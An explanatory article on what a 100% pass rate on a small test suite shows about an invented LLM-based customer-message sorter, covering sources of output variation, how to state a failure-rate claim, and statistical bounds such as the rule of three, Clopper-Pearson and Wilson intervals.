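# Can a small test suite certify a component built on a language model? What a 100% pass rate shows

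## What a passing test shows when the output can vary

A software test gives a program an input and checks the output against a rule for what counts as correct. When every test in a set passes, programmers usually consider the program ready for release. This habit developed around programs that always return the same output for the same input. Many programs now send text to a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and use its reply. The model can reply differently to the same text on the next request, so a passing test provides less information than it would for ordinary code.

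In an invented example, a company receives 2,000 customer messages a day, and a language model sorts them into eight queues such as billing, deliveries and account access. About 2% of the messages, or 40 a day, are urgent. The team that built the sorter wrote 20 test messages and ran each once, and all 20 went to the right queue. The team wants the sorter to misroute fewer than 1% of all messages, or fewer than 20 a day, and to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages, or less than one every 25 days.

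The *component* is the part of the program whose output comes from the language model. It includes the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with every message), the settings, the tools and the surrounding code. A *case* is one test message plus the rule for what counts as a correct result. A *run* is one execution of the component on one case. The 20 cases form the *suite*. The *grader* is the code, person or other language model that decides whether a run passed. These terms vary between companies, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

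The *pass rate* is the share of test runs that passed, which here is 20 out of 20, or 100%. The *failure rate* is the probability that the component fails on an input drawn from real use. Both of the team's targets are limits on failure rates, which the team has to infer because no test report contains them.

### One pass on one input

Suppose the team had built the sorter from keyword rules, so that any message with the word "refund" goes to billing. Such a program is deterministic, meaning a given input always produces the same output. If it sends "Where is my refund?" to billing once, it will do so every time until someone edits the rules, so one run is enough to test that message. As with any ordinary software, passing that test doesn't show what the program would do with a different input, such as "I want my money back".

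When a component uses a language model, one passing run doesn't show that it will always handle the tested message correctly. The component fails on message $x$ with some probability $f(x)$. For the keyword rules, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and a single run shows which. For the model-backed sorter, $f(x)$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and a single pass rules out only the value 1. A message that the sorter sends to the wrong queue one time in ten will pass a single run nine times in ten. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares the result to a flaky test, which passes today and fails tomorrow although nobody has changed the program.

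### Variation from sampling

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The number $T$ is the *temperature*. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely token.

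Suppose that for the message "You charged me twice and now I can't log in", the token for billing scores one point higher than the token for account access, and the other six queues score too low to matter. At temperature 1, the component answers "billing" 73% of the time and "account access" 27%. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. At 0.1, it answers "account access" only about once in 20,000 runs. If billing is the right answer, this case will probably pass a single run at any of these settings, but at temperature 1 the component would still get the message wrong more than a quarter of the time in use.

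On many current models, the team can no longer address variation in the output by setting the temperature to zero, which would make the software always take the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pozo Ramos in *temperature*, a glossary entry that the programming site Real Python updated in October 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that users also could not set the temperature on the reasoning models in their study, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

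### Variation at temperature zero

Even where the temperature can be set, setting it to zero does not guarantee a repeatable answer, as Anthropic has warned in its API reference. The best-known measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 replies placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

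This variation comes from rounding. Computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the same batch gives the same result every time, and that results vary because the number of other people using the server varies. It rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. A team that runs its suite on a quiet evening may therefore be testing slightly different arithmetic from what its customers get on a busy Monday morning.

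These rounding differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest. Repeating a run under the same conditions produced no changes. If changes occurred independently at the 0.19% rate, a five-token answer would contain at least one about 1% of the time and a 500-token chain of reasoning about 61% of the time, though many of these changes would not affect the final answer.

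Longer outputs seem to vary more. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, at the low numerical precision common in practice, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1.71 points for a model of similar size that does not reason at length. The variation almost disappeared with higher-precision arithmetic.

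Rounding is therefore probably a minor source of error compared with sampling for a sorter that answers with a single queue name, and it will show up on borderline messages. It is also easy to overlook. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no numerical difference with texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but the same model showed differences at more than half of its steps with texts of 256 tokens. A team that tested only with 512-token texts would conclude that its component was repeatable.

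Engineers can remove the batch effect. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new routines were slower. A separate job of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two such versions, against 26 with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. A team can make this change only if it runs its own server, because a team that rents a model through someone else's interface can't choose the arithmetic routines.

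Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same multi-step assignments, such as researching a question on the web or changing an airline booking. Each model attempted each assignment five times, with the temperature at zero where that setting was available. Models that could complete an assignment often failed it on some attempts, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Sorting a message is much simpler, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result shows that a capable model can pass a case on one run and fail it on another.

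### Two unknowns behind one pass rate

The failure rate combines what happens on each message with how often each message turns up. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the next message is $x$, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x).$$

The team tested each of its 20 messages only once, so it does not know how often any of them would fail if repeated. It also has no observations of $f$ for the messages it never tried.

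Two components can both have a failure rate of 2% but fail in different ways. One misroutes every message in Portuguese, which makes up 2% of the mail, and sorts everything else correctly. The other misroutes each message with probability 2%, whatever its content. Real components mix the two patterns, and the mix can differ between tasks that look equally hard from their average scores. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example from two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their accuracy varied a good deal from question to question. On questions about the validity of logical arguments, accuracy varied less between questions, and the models more often gave both right and wrong answers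 to the same question.

NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is always harder to estimate precisely, because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore show a clear difference in benchmark accuracy but no clear difference in generalized accuracy.

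"All 20 tests passed" is a benchmark result. It means that one version of the component produced one output for each of 20 messages the team chose, and the grader accepted them all. "It works 100% of the time" is a claim about 730,000 messages in the coming year, nearly all of which haven't been written yet. A component that misrouted 5% of messages, five times the team's limit, would still pass 20 randomly chosen cases about 36% of the time. The evidence on urgent messages is even weaker, because a random sample of 20 would include none about two-thirds of the time.

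Small suites are still useful early in development. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because early changes to a component tend to have large effects, which a small sample can reveal. This supports using the 20 messages to compare one draft of the prompt with the next, but not to claim that the error rate is below 1%.

### When a finite suite settles the matter

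A finite suite can prove that some components will not fail. Suppose customers picked one of 300 product names from a menu, and the component assigned each name to a queue. The team could run all 300 names and check every answer. If every answer were correct, that would establish a failure rate of zero, provided four conditions held.

The version has to stay frozen, including the prompt, the surrounding code and the model. The team controls the prompt and the code but may not control the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can replace a model with a new version under the same name.

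The grader has to be right. If the answer key lists a product under the wrong queue, a component can pass every test only by repeating the mistake. Published test sets can contain errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each input has to produce the same output every time. Server software whose results don't depend on batch size achieves this on one type of chip, but the output can still change on another, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). With only 300 inputs, a simpler way is to store the checked answers in a table and look them up, which removes the model from daily use.

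Finally, the cases have to include every input the component can receive. The input is everything that reaches the model, including the date or the customer's order history if the prompt contains them. No team can test every input when it includes free text. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word strings, and although most are nonsense, the sensible ones far outnumber the cases in any suite a team could run. The message sorter therefore fails this condition as long as customers write in their own words. If its output were perfectly repeatable, the 20 messages that passed would pass every time, but the team would still have to estimate the failure rate on all other messages from a sample.

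## Stating the claim and the acceptable failure rate

No test can confirm or refute the statement "the sorter works" until the team has agreed what would count against it. To make the statement testable, the team has to settle five points: what counts as a failure, over which inputs, for which version of the component, below what rate, and with what confidence. Its first claim might read:

> With 95% confidence, version 14 of the sorter has a less than 1% chance of choosing the wrong queue under the routing rules for a message drawn at random from next quarter's customer mail.

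In symbols, the team wants to show at confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\text{version } v \text{ fails on } x\big] < p_{\max}.$$

Here $P$ is the operational profile (the probability distribution of the messages the sorter receives in real use), $p_{\max}$ is the 1% limit, and $\delta$ is 5%.

### Filling in the five parts

A definition of failure needs written routing rules. Without them, two colleagues could disagree about whether "You charged me twice and now I can't log in" belongs in billing or account access, and the result would depend on who did the grading. The rules must also cover a reply that names no queue and a request that times out. For the second claim, the team must define "urgent", for example as a report of fraud or of a dangerous product. In this example, sending an urgent message to any wrong queue counts as a miss.

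The inputs include everything that can change the result, including the date. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without a failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. A claim should therefore state the period it covers and any inputs it leaves out, such as messages that contain only a photo.

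The team needs more than the model's name to identify the version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI agents (systems that act through other software) at financial firms. Each record covers one deployment, including the model version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the hosting and the date. It also gives the period for which the claim is valid and lists the changes that void it. For the sorter, those changes would include a new prompt and a new model.

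The confidence level limits how often a sorter that fails too often would still pass the test. At 95%, a sorter whose true failure rate is 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for claims of this form, such as the claim that a system's response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. The programmer describes the possible prompts as a graph whose points are concepts or questions and whose lines join related ones. The program picks part of the graph at random, fits it into a sentence template and sends the result to the model. From $k$ acceptable responses to $N$ independent prompts, it calculates lower and upper limits for the true probability of an acceptable response, using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard calculation from 1934. The team with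 the sorter needs only the lower limit, which gives the highest failure rate still compatible with its results.

With this approach, Chaudhary and colleagues found that a small Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, at 95% confidence. That rate applies to the hostile prompts their program generated, and ordinary users might see a leak far less often. Similarly, the team testing the sorter could use a program to combine complaint types, products and languages into thousands of independent test messages and calculate a valid bound from the results, but they would still need evidence that customers write messages like those.

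### From cost and volume to a rate

The acceptable failure rate depends on how many failures the company can bear. Suppose staff need three minutes to read and forward a misrouted message. Twenty of these a day take an hour of staff time. The company accepts that, so the limit is 20 out of 2,000 messages, or 1%. Missing an urgent message does much more harm, because a fraud may continue while the message waits. The company decides it can bear about 15 of these a year, or one every 25 days. About 1,000 urgent messages arrive in 25 days, so the limit is 1 in 1,000.

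Both limits assume that nobody catches the error in time. If later checks catch a share $c$ of the failures before they do harm, the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{H}{V(1-c)},$$

where $V$ is the number of messages a day and $H$ is the number of harmful failures a day that the company can bear. For urgent messages, $V$ is 40 and $H$ is 0.04. If staff in the wrong queue spotted 90% of the stray urgent messages in time, the sorter could miss 1 in 100 of them and the company would still suffer only one harmful miss every 25 days.

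The team has to measure $c$ too, because people who see mostly correct results may stop checking. Under the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose, a claim about human supervision fails if the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the required reliability depends on supervision. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

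Some teams can't put a figure on the cost of a failure. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers other reference points, including human performance, similar products and the previous version of the application. If the clerks who used to sort the mail misrouted 3% of it, a 1% limit would be a clear improvement.

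### Separate claims for severe failures

A single limit on all misroutes would not protect the urgent messages. Suppose the sorter missed 40% of the urgent messages and routed everything else correctly. It would misroute 16 messages a day, or 0.8% of the total, which is within the 1% limit. But it would be missing urgent messages at 400 times the acceptable rate.

Rabanser and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed a reliability score for AI agents. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, they divided reliability into four dimensions, which they measured with twelve metrics:

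- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm follows.

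Their overall score averages the first three and leaves safety out. They argue that averaging would hide rare severe failures, as when an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, can also hide such failures. The score is 0.99 whether 1% of tasks have violations of the highest severity (weight 1) or 4% have violations of the lowest (weight 0.25). For the sorter, a separate limit on missed urgent messages makes such weights unnecessary.

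Progress on the four dimensions has been uneven. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than the overall reliability score. Most models handled tool errors well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Models' stated confidence came to match their results more closely. But on a test of general assistant tasks, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some were worse. In simulated customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

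These metrics complement a failure rate but can't replace it. Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency on a task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. A sorter that sends every Portuguese message to the wrong queue has $\hat{p} = 0$ on those messages, so it gets a perfect consistency score of 1. Predictability matters most to a team that plans a later check, because a sorter that can flag its likely errors can pass those messages to a person.

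### Levels in safety standards

Engineers in safety-critical industries also demand lower failure rates where the consequences are worse. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level is a range for the probability of failing when needed. Annex D of the standard's seventh part lists how many demands in a row the software must have handled without failure to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table:

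| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Even the lowest level calls for 15 times as many successes as the team's 20. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a message sorter is not a safety system. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers existing software with a history of use, and its figures hold only under stated preconditions.

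By contrast, DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, ranks software by the rigour of its development and does not let engineers turn that rank into a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor favour this position, objecting that statistical methods assume a program has the same probability of success every time it runs, although stored data and a changing environment can alter it. This objection carries less weight for a sorter that handles each message separately. If the team draws messages at random, some can be much harder than others without making the calculation invalid. The sorter's version and the mix of messages have to stay the same, however, and Daniels and Tudor are right that a small change in either can invalidate the result.

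### What "certify" means

When Chaudhary and colleagues certify a system, they calculate limits on how often it behaves as desired, and a team can do this soundly for its own product without an outside assessor. In standards work, certification means that an independent third party attests that something meets stated requirements, as defined in ISO/IEC 17000. Where a law requires a certificate, the issuer and the rules applied also matter. Official approval doesn't always require a failure rate, and regulators can approve an aircraft whose software hasn't been assigned one.

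Hsu and colleagues separate these kinds of evidence into three levels of assurance. An institution reaches the first level by compiling its own evidence and the second by testing the deployment in its own environment. The third requires a qualified independent assessor to run the same tests. The sorter's team could not go beyond the second level on its own, however many messages it tested.

### Official guidance on sample sizes

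IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. These numbers are meant as good practice for covering a topic, and they are too small to support a claim of a low failure rate. A sorter that misrouted 1% of messages would pass a test of 50 randomly chosen messages about 60% of the time, and a test of 200 about 13% of the time.

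A footnote in the guidelines underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only about 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

For the most serious harms, such as illegal content, IMDA recommends "hard-gates", which allow no failures in the test. It acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases. A hard gate therefore applies only to known test cases, and the team still needs a separate limit on the failure rate in use.

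Other official guidance leaves the number to the evaluator. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), refers evaluators to power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents research by Rabanser and colleagues, the draft treats the number of runs per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and that evaluators should report the severity of failures alongside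 the average. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a second draft, which describes how organisations can design assessments around their own objectives.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

IMDA advises setting the threshold before testing, to prevent "moving goalposts". If the team accepts the sorter only when all 20 randomly chosen cases pass, a sorter that misroutes 5% of messages has the 36% chance of acceptance mentioned earlier. If the team would also accept 19 out of 20 after seeing one failure, that chance rises to 74%, even if its written rule required all 20.

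Changing the definition of failure has the same effect. If the customer who was charged twice is sent to the account access queue, someone on the team will probably argue that this queue was acceptable too. If the team writes down what counts as a failure before running the tests, the question is settled before anyone has a result to defend.

IMDA allows teams to tighten or relax a threshold after testing if they document the evidence for the change. For example, the company could reasonably accept a higher rate of missed urgent messages once it had added a reliable check later in the process. But if the test results themselves prompted the change, the team needs fresh cases to support the new claim, because it chose the new limit knowing how the old cases had turned out.

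## Calculating what an unbroken run of passes shows

The team has set a 1% limit on the sorter's failure rate, and the sorter has passed all 20 tests. To judge whether this shows that the sorter meets the limit, the team needs to know how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of 20 passes in a row.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the sorter fails on a randomly drawn message with probability $p$. It passes one test with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. A sorter that misroutes 1% of messages passes 20 tests in a row about 82% of the time. The chance falls to 12% at a failure rate of 10%, and to about 1% at a failure rate of 20%.

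The upper bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which an unbroken run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 20$, the twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%. At that rate the sorter would misroute about 278 of a day's 2,000 messages, almost 14 times the team's limit of 20. Solving the same equation for the confidence level shows that the 20 passes give the team $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, confidence in the 1% limit.

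The formula holds only if the team draws its test messages independently and at random from real mail, and if the grader notices every failure. The team in the example wrote its 20 messages itself, so strictly speaking it can't claim even the 13.9% bound, which assumes a random sample. If all 20 messages were rewordings of one complaint, passing them all might be little more informative than passing one, and the bound after one pass is 95%.

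There is a shortcut for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Doctors call this the rule of three and use it to judge treatments that have not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. The paper gives it for samples of more than 30. The approximation is rougher in smaller samples, but it overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate rather than underestimating it. For 20 passes, it gives 15% instead of 13.9%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

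| Passes without a failure | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | Rule of three | Misrouted messages a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 518 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 278 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% | 99 |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% | 2 |

The last three rows show the smallest numbers of passes that bring the bound below 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many passes. The 0.1% row matches the team's limit for missed urgent messages, but it applies to that limit only if all 2,995 test messages are urgent.

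A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit a textbook case about a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its reaction rate at 1.8%, so it could still have caused serious reactions 12 times as often as the old one.

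### Four methods applied to 20 out of 20

Most introductory statistics courses teach a different calculation, the normal approximation or Wald interval. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that failed, the 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

With no failures, $\hat{p}$ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. A team using this formula would report a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, whether it had run 20 tests or one. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, fails in the same way, because resampling 20 passes produces only passes.

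Three other methods give a usable answer. The 13.9% bound comes from the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" method, which uses the binomial probabilities directly. The Wilson interval, from 1927, uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the uncertainty from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one, so the interval does not shrink to zero width when there are no failures. Its upper limit is then $z^2/(n+z^2)$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit and 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval.

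The third is Bayesian. It represents beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, starting with a *prior* and updating it with the test results. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds $q$ after $n$ passes is $(1-q)^{n+1}$. The exact calculation has $n$ as the exponent, so the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra pass.

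| Method | One-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 13.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.3% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end, so its upper end is a one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence. Someone who compared Wilson's two-sided 16.1% from one program with the exact one-sided 13.9% from another would wrongly conclude that Wilson was the more cautious method. The exact method gives the higher limit when both figures are one-sided or both are two-sided.

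The one-sided limit suits the team's claim, which concerns only how high the failure rate might be. After an unbroken run, the lower end of an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a drawback for researchers who want to show that a model is at least somewhat dangerous. If harmful outputs are rare, they need a very large number of samples to raise the lower limit on the probability of harm above zero.

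### How often the intervals are right

The *coverage* of a method for calculating intervals is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. A good method for 95% intervals should have coverage of about 95%. Nobody knows the true failure rate of a real component, so researchers measure coverage on simulated results, where they set the true rate themselves.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulated test results to measure how often 95% intervals contain a language model's true accuracy. It draws 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generates 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation in large samples, but even with 100 cases, intervals from that approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the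 time, and with fewer cases they did worse. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

For real results from a benchmark of 20 questions, some of the intervals from the normal approximation had zero width, and others extended past 100% accuracy. The benchmark required models to spell out strings of letters using 26 software tools, one for each letter.

The average coverage of 92.5% overstates how well the normal approximation would work for the sorter, because the component failed often in most of these simulations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%. Coverage averaged 69% with 15 cases, and was 17% in the worst combination of pass rate and sample size. A component that passes 98% of cases will pass 15 in a row about 74% of the time, and each time it does, the zero-width interval misses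 the true rate. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, as might occur with factory defects. It rises to 94.5% at 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure. Their upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 tests but just below it with 592, so all of these samples then count as misses.

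The choice of method matters much less when failures are common. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with an observed rate of 88%, where the normal approximation gives an interval of 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson method gives 83.8% to 91.2%. A team used to results like these might not notice the problem with the normal approximation until its component passed every test.

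None of the simpler methods works well for cases that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Even Clopper-Pearson is exact only for independent cases. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped cases, with some groups harder than others. Only a Bayesian calculation that modelled the groups, of the methods they tried, had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

### Average accuracy or a guarantee

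Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. Arawjo also chooses Wilson, and Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". It is conservative because test results come in whole numbers of failures, so no method can achieve exactly 95% coverage at every failure rate. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, so it usually exceeds it. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly report in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that, with 20 cases and a nominal one-sided level of 97.5%, its coverage is commonly above 98.5%.

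But Brown and colleagues make an exception for anyone who needs strict adherence to the stated level, as a certifier does. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. In Arawjo's simulations, the worst coverage of any combination was 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson and 90.8% for Wilson. Garthwaite and colleagues argue that most popular alternatives don't produce confidence intervals at all, because a confidence interval's coverage must by definition never fall below the stated level. They propose a weaker standard, which Clopper-Pearson meets and Wilson does not, that coverage must average at least 95% within each narrow range of failure rates.

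After the sorter passes 20 tests, Wilson's one-sided limit on its failure rate is 11.9%, so the team would rule out a failure rate of 12%. But a sorter that misroutes 12% of messages passes 20 random tests 7.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% risk the team agreed to accept. With the exact bound, a sorter whose failure rate is above the limit never has more than a 5% chance of passing all 20 tests.

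The objection about waste is also much weaker after an unbroken run. Clopper-Pearson is conservative over most failure rates, but in this case its one-sided limit is exactly the failure rate that gives such a run a 5% chance. The team would need 299 passes to bring that limit below 1%, compared with 268 for Wilson's. Running 31 more test messages seems reasonable for a claim that other people will rely on. Wilson is the better choice for following the sorter's accuracy from one draft to the next, where nobody needs a guarantee.

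### What 95% confidence means

The calculation started from an assumed failure rate and gave the probability of the test result. It doesn't show that "there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 13.9%". That misreading is tempting, but it starts from the test result and gives a probability for the failure rate.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 different sorters, each of which misroutes 20% of messages. About 12 will pass all 20 tests by luck. For each of those 12, the company will state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and it will be wrong every time. The method's error rate is still below 5%, because the other 988 sorters fail at least one test and get upper bounds above 20%, which are correct. If each sorter instead misroutes only 0.1% of messages, about 980 will pass, and the company's statement will be true for all of them.

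So 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound across all the tests someone might run. The probability that the bound is correct for a sorter that has just passed also depends on how good sorters usually are, which we can't learn from the 20 results. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often confuse confidence intervals with Bayesian *credible intervals*, which do give a probability for the failure rate but require choosing a prior.

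Another mistake is to treat the bound as an estimate. The figure of 278 misrouted messages a day is close to the worst case consistent with the tests, but a sorter that misroutes none would also have passed all 20. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which using an upper bound as an estimate, though it seems cautious, would have made a test result look less worrying than it was. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her. The rule of three puts the rate of false alarms at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder would be less than 2%. The parents and their colleagues had good reason to expect fewer false alarms, and their best estimate of the rate was less than a third of the upper limit, which raised the chance to about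 5%.

### Predicting the next uses

The team may care less about the failure rate than about what will happen tomorrow. A Bayesian calculation can answer that directly, and with a uniform prior it needs no calculus. Pick a number between 0 and 1 at random and let it be the failure rate. Then pick another random number for each run, and count the run as a failure if its number is lower than the failure rate. All of the first $n$ runs pass only if the failure rate is the smallest of $n+1$ random numbers, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. By the same argument, $n+m$ runs all pass with probability $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next $m$ runs all pass, once $n$ have passed:

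$$\Pr(\text{next } m \text{ all pass} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For $m = 1$, this is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After 20 passes, the next message has a 21 in 22 chance of going to the right queue, or about 95%. The chance that the next 20 messages all go to the right queue is 21 in 41, or 51%. For a whole day's 2,000 messages, it is 21 in 2,021, or about 1%. Under these assumptions, the team should expect about 91 misrouted messages a day.

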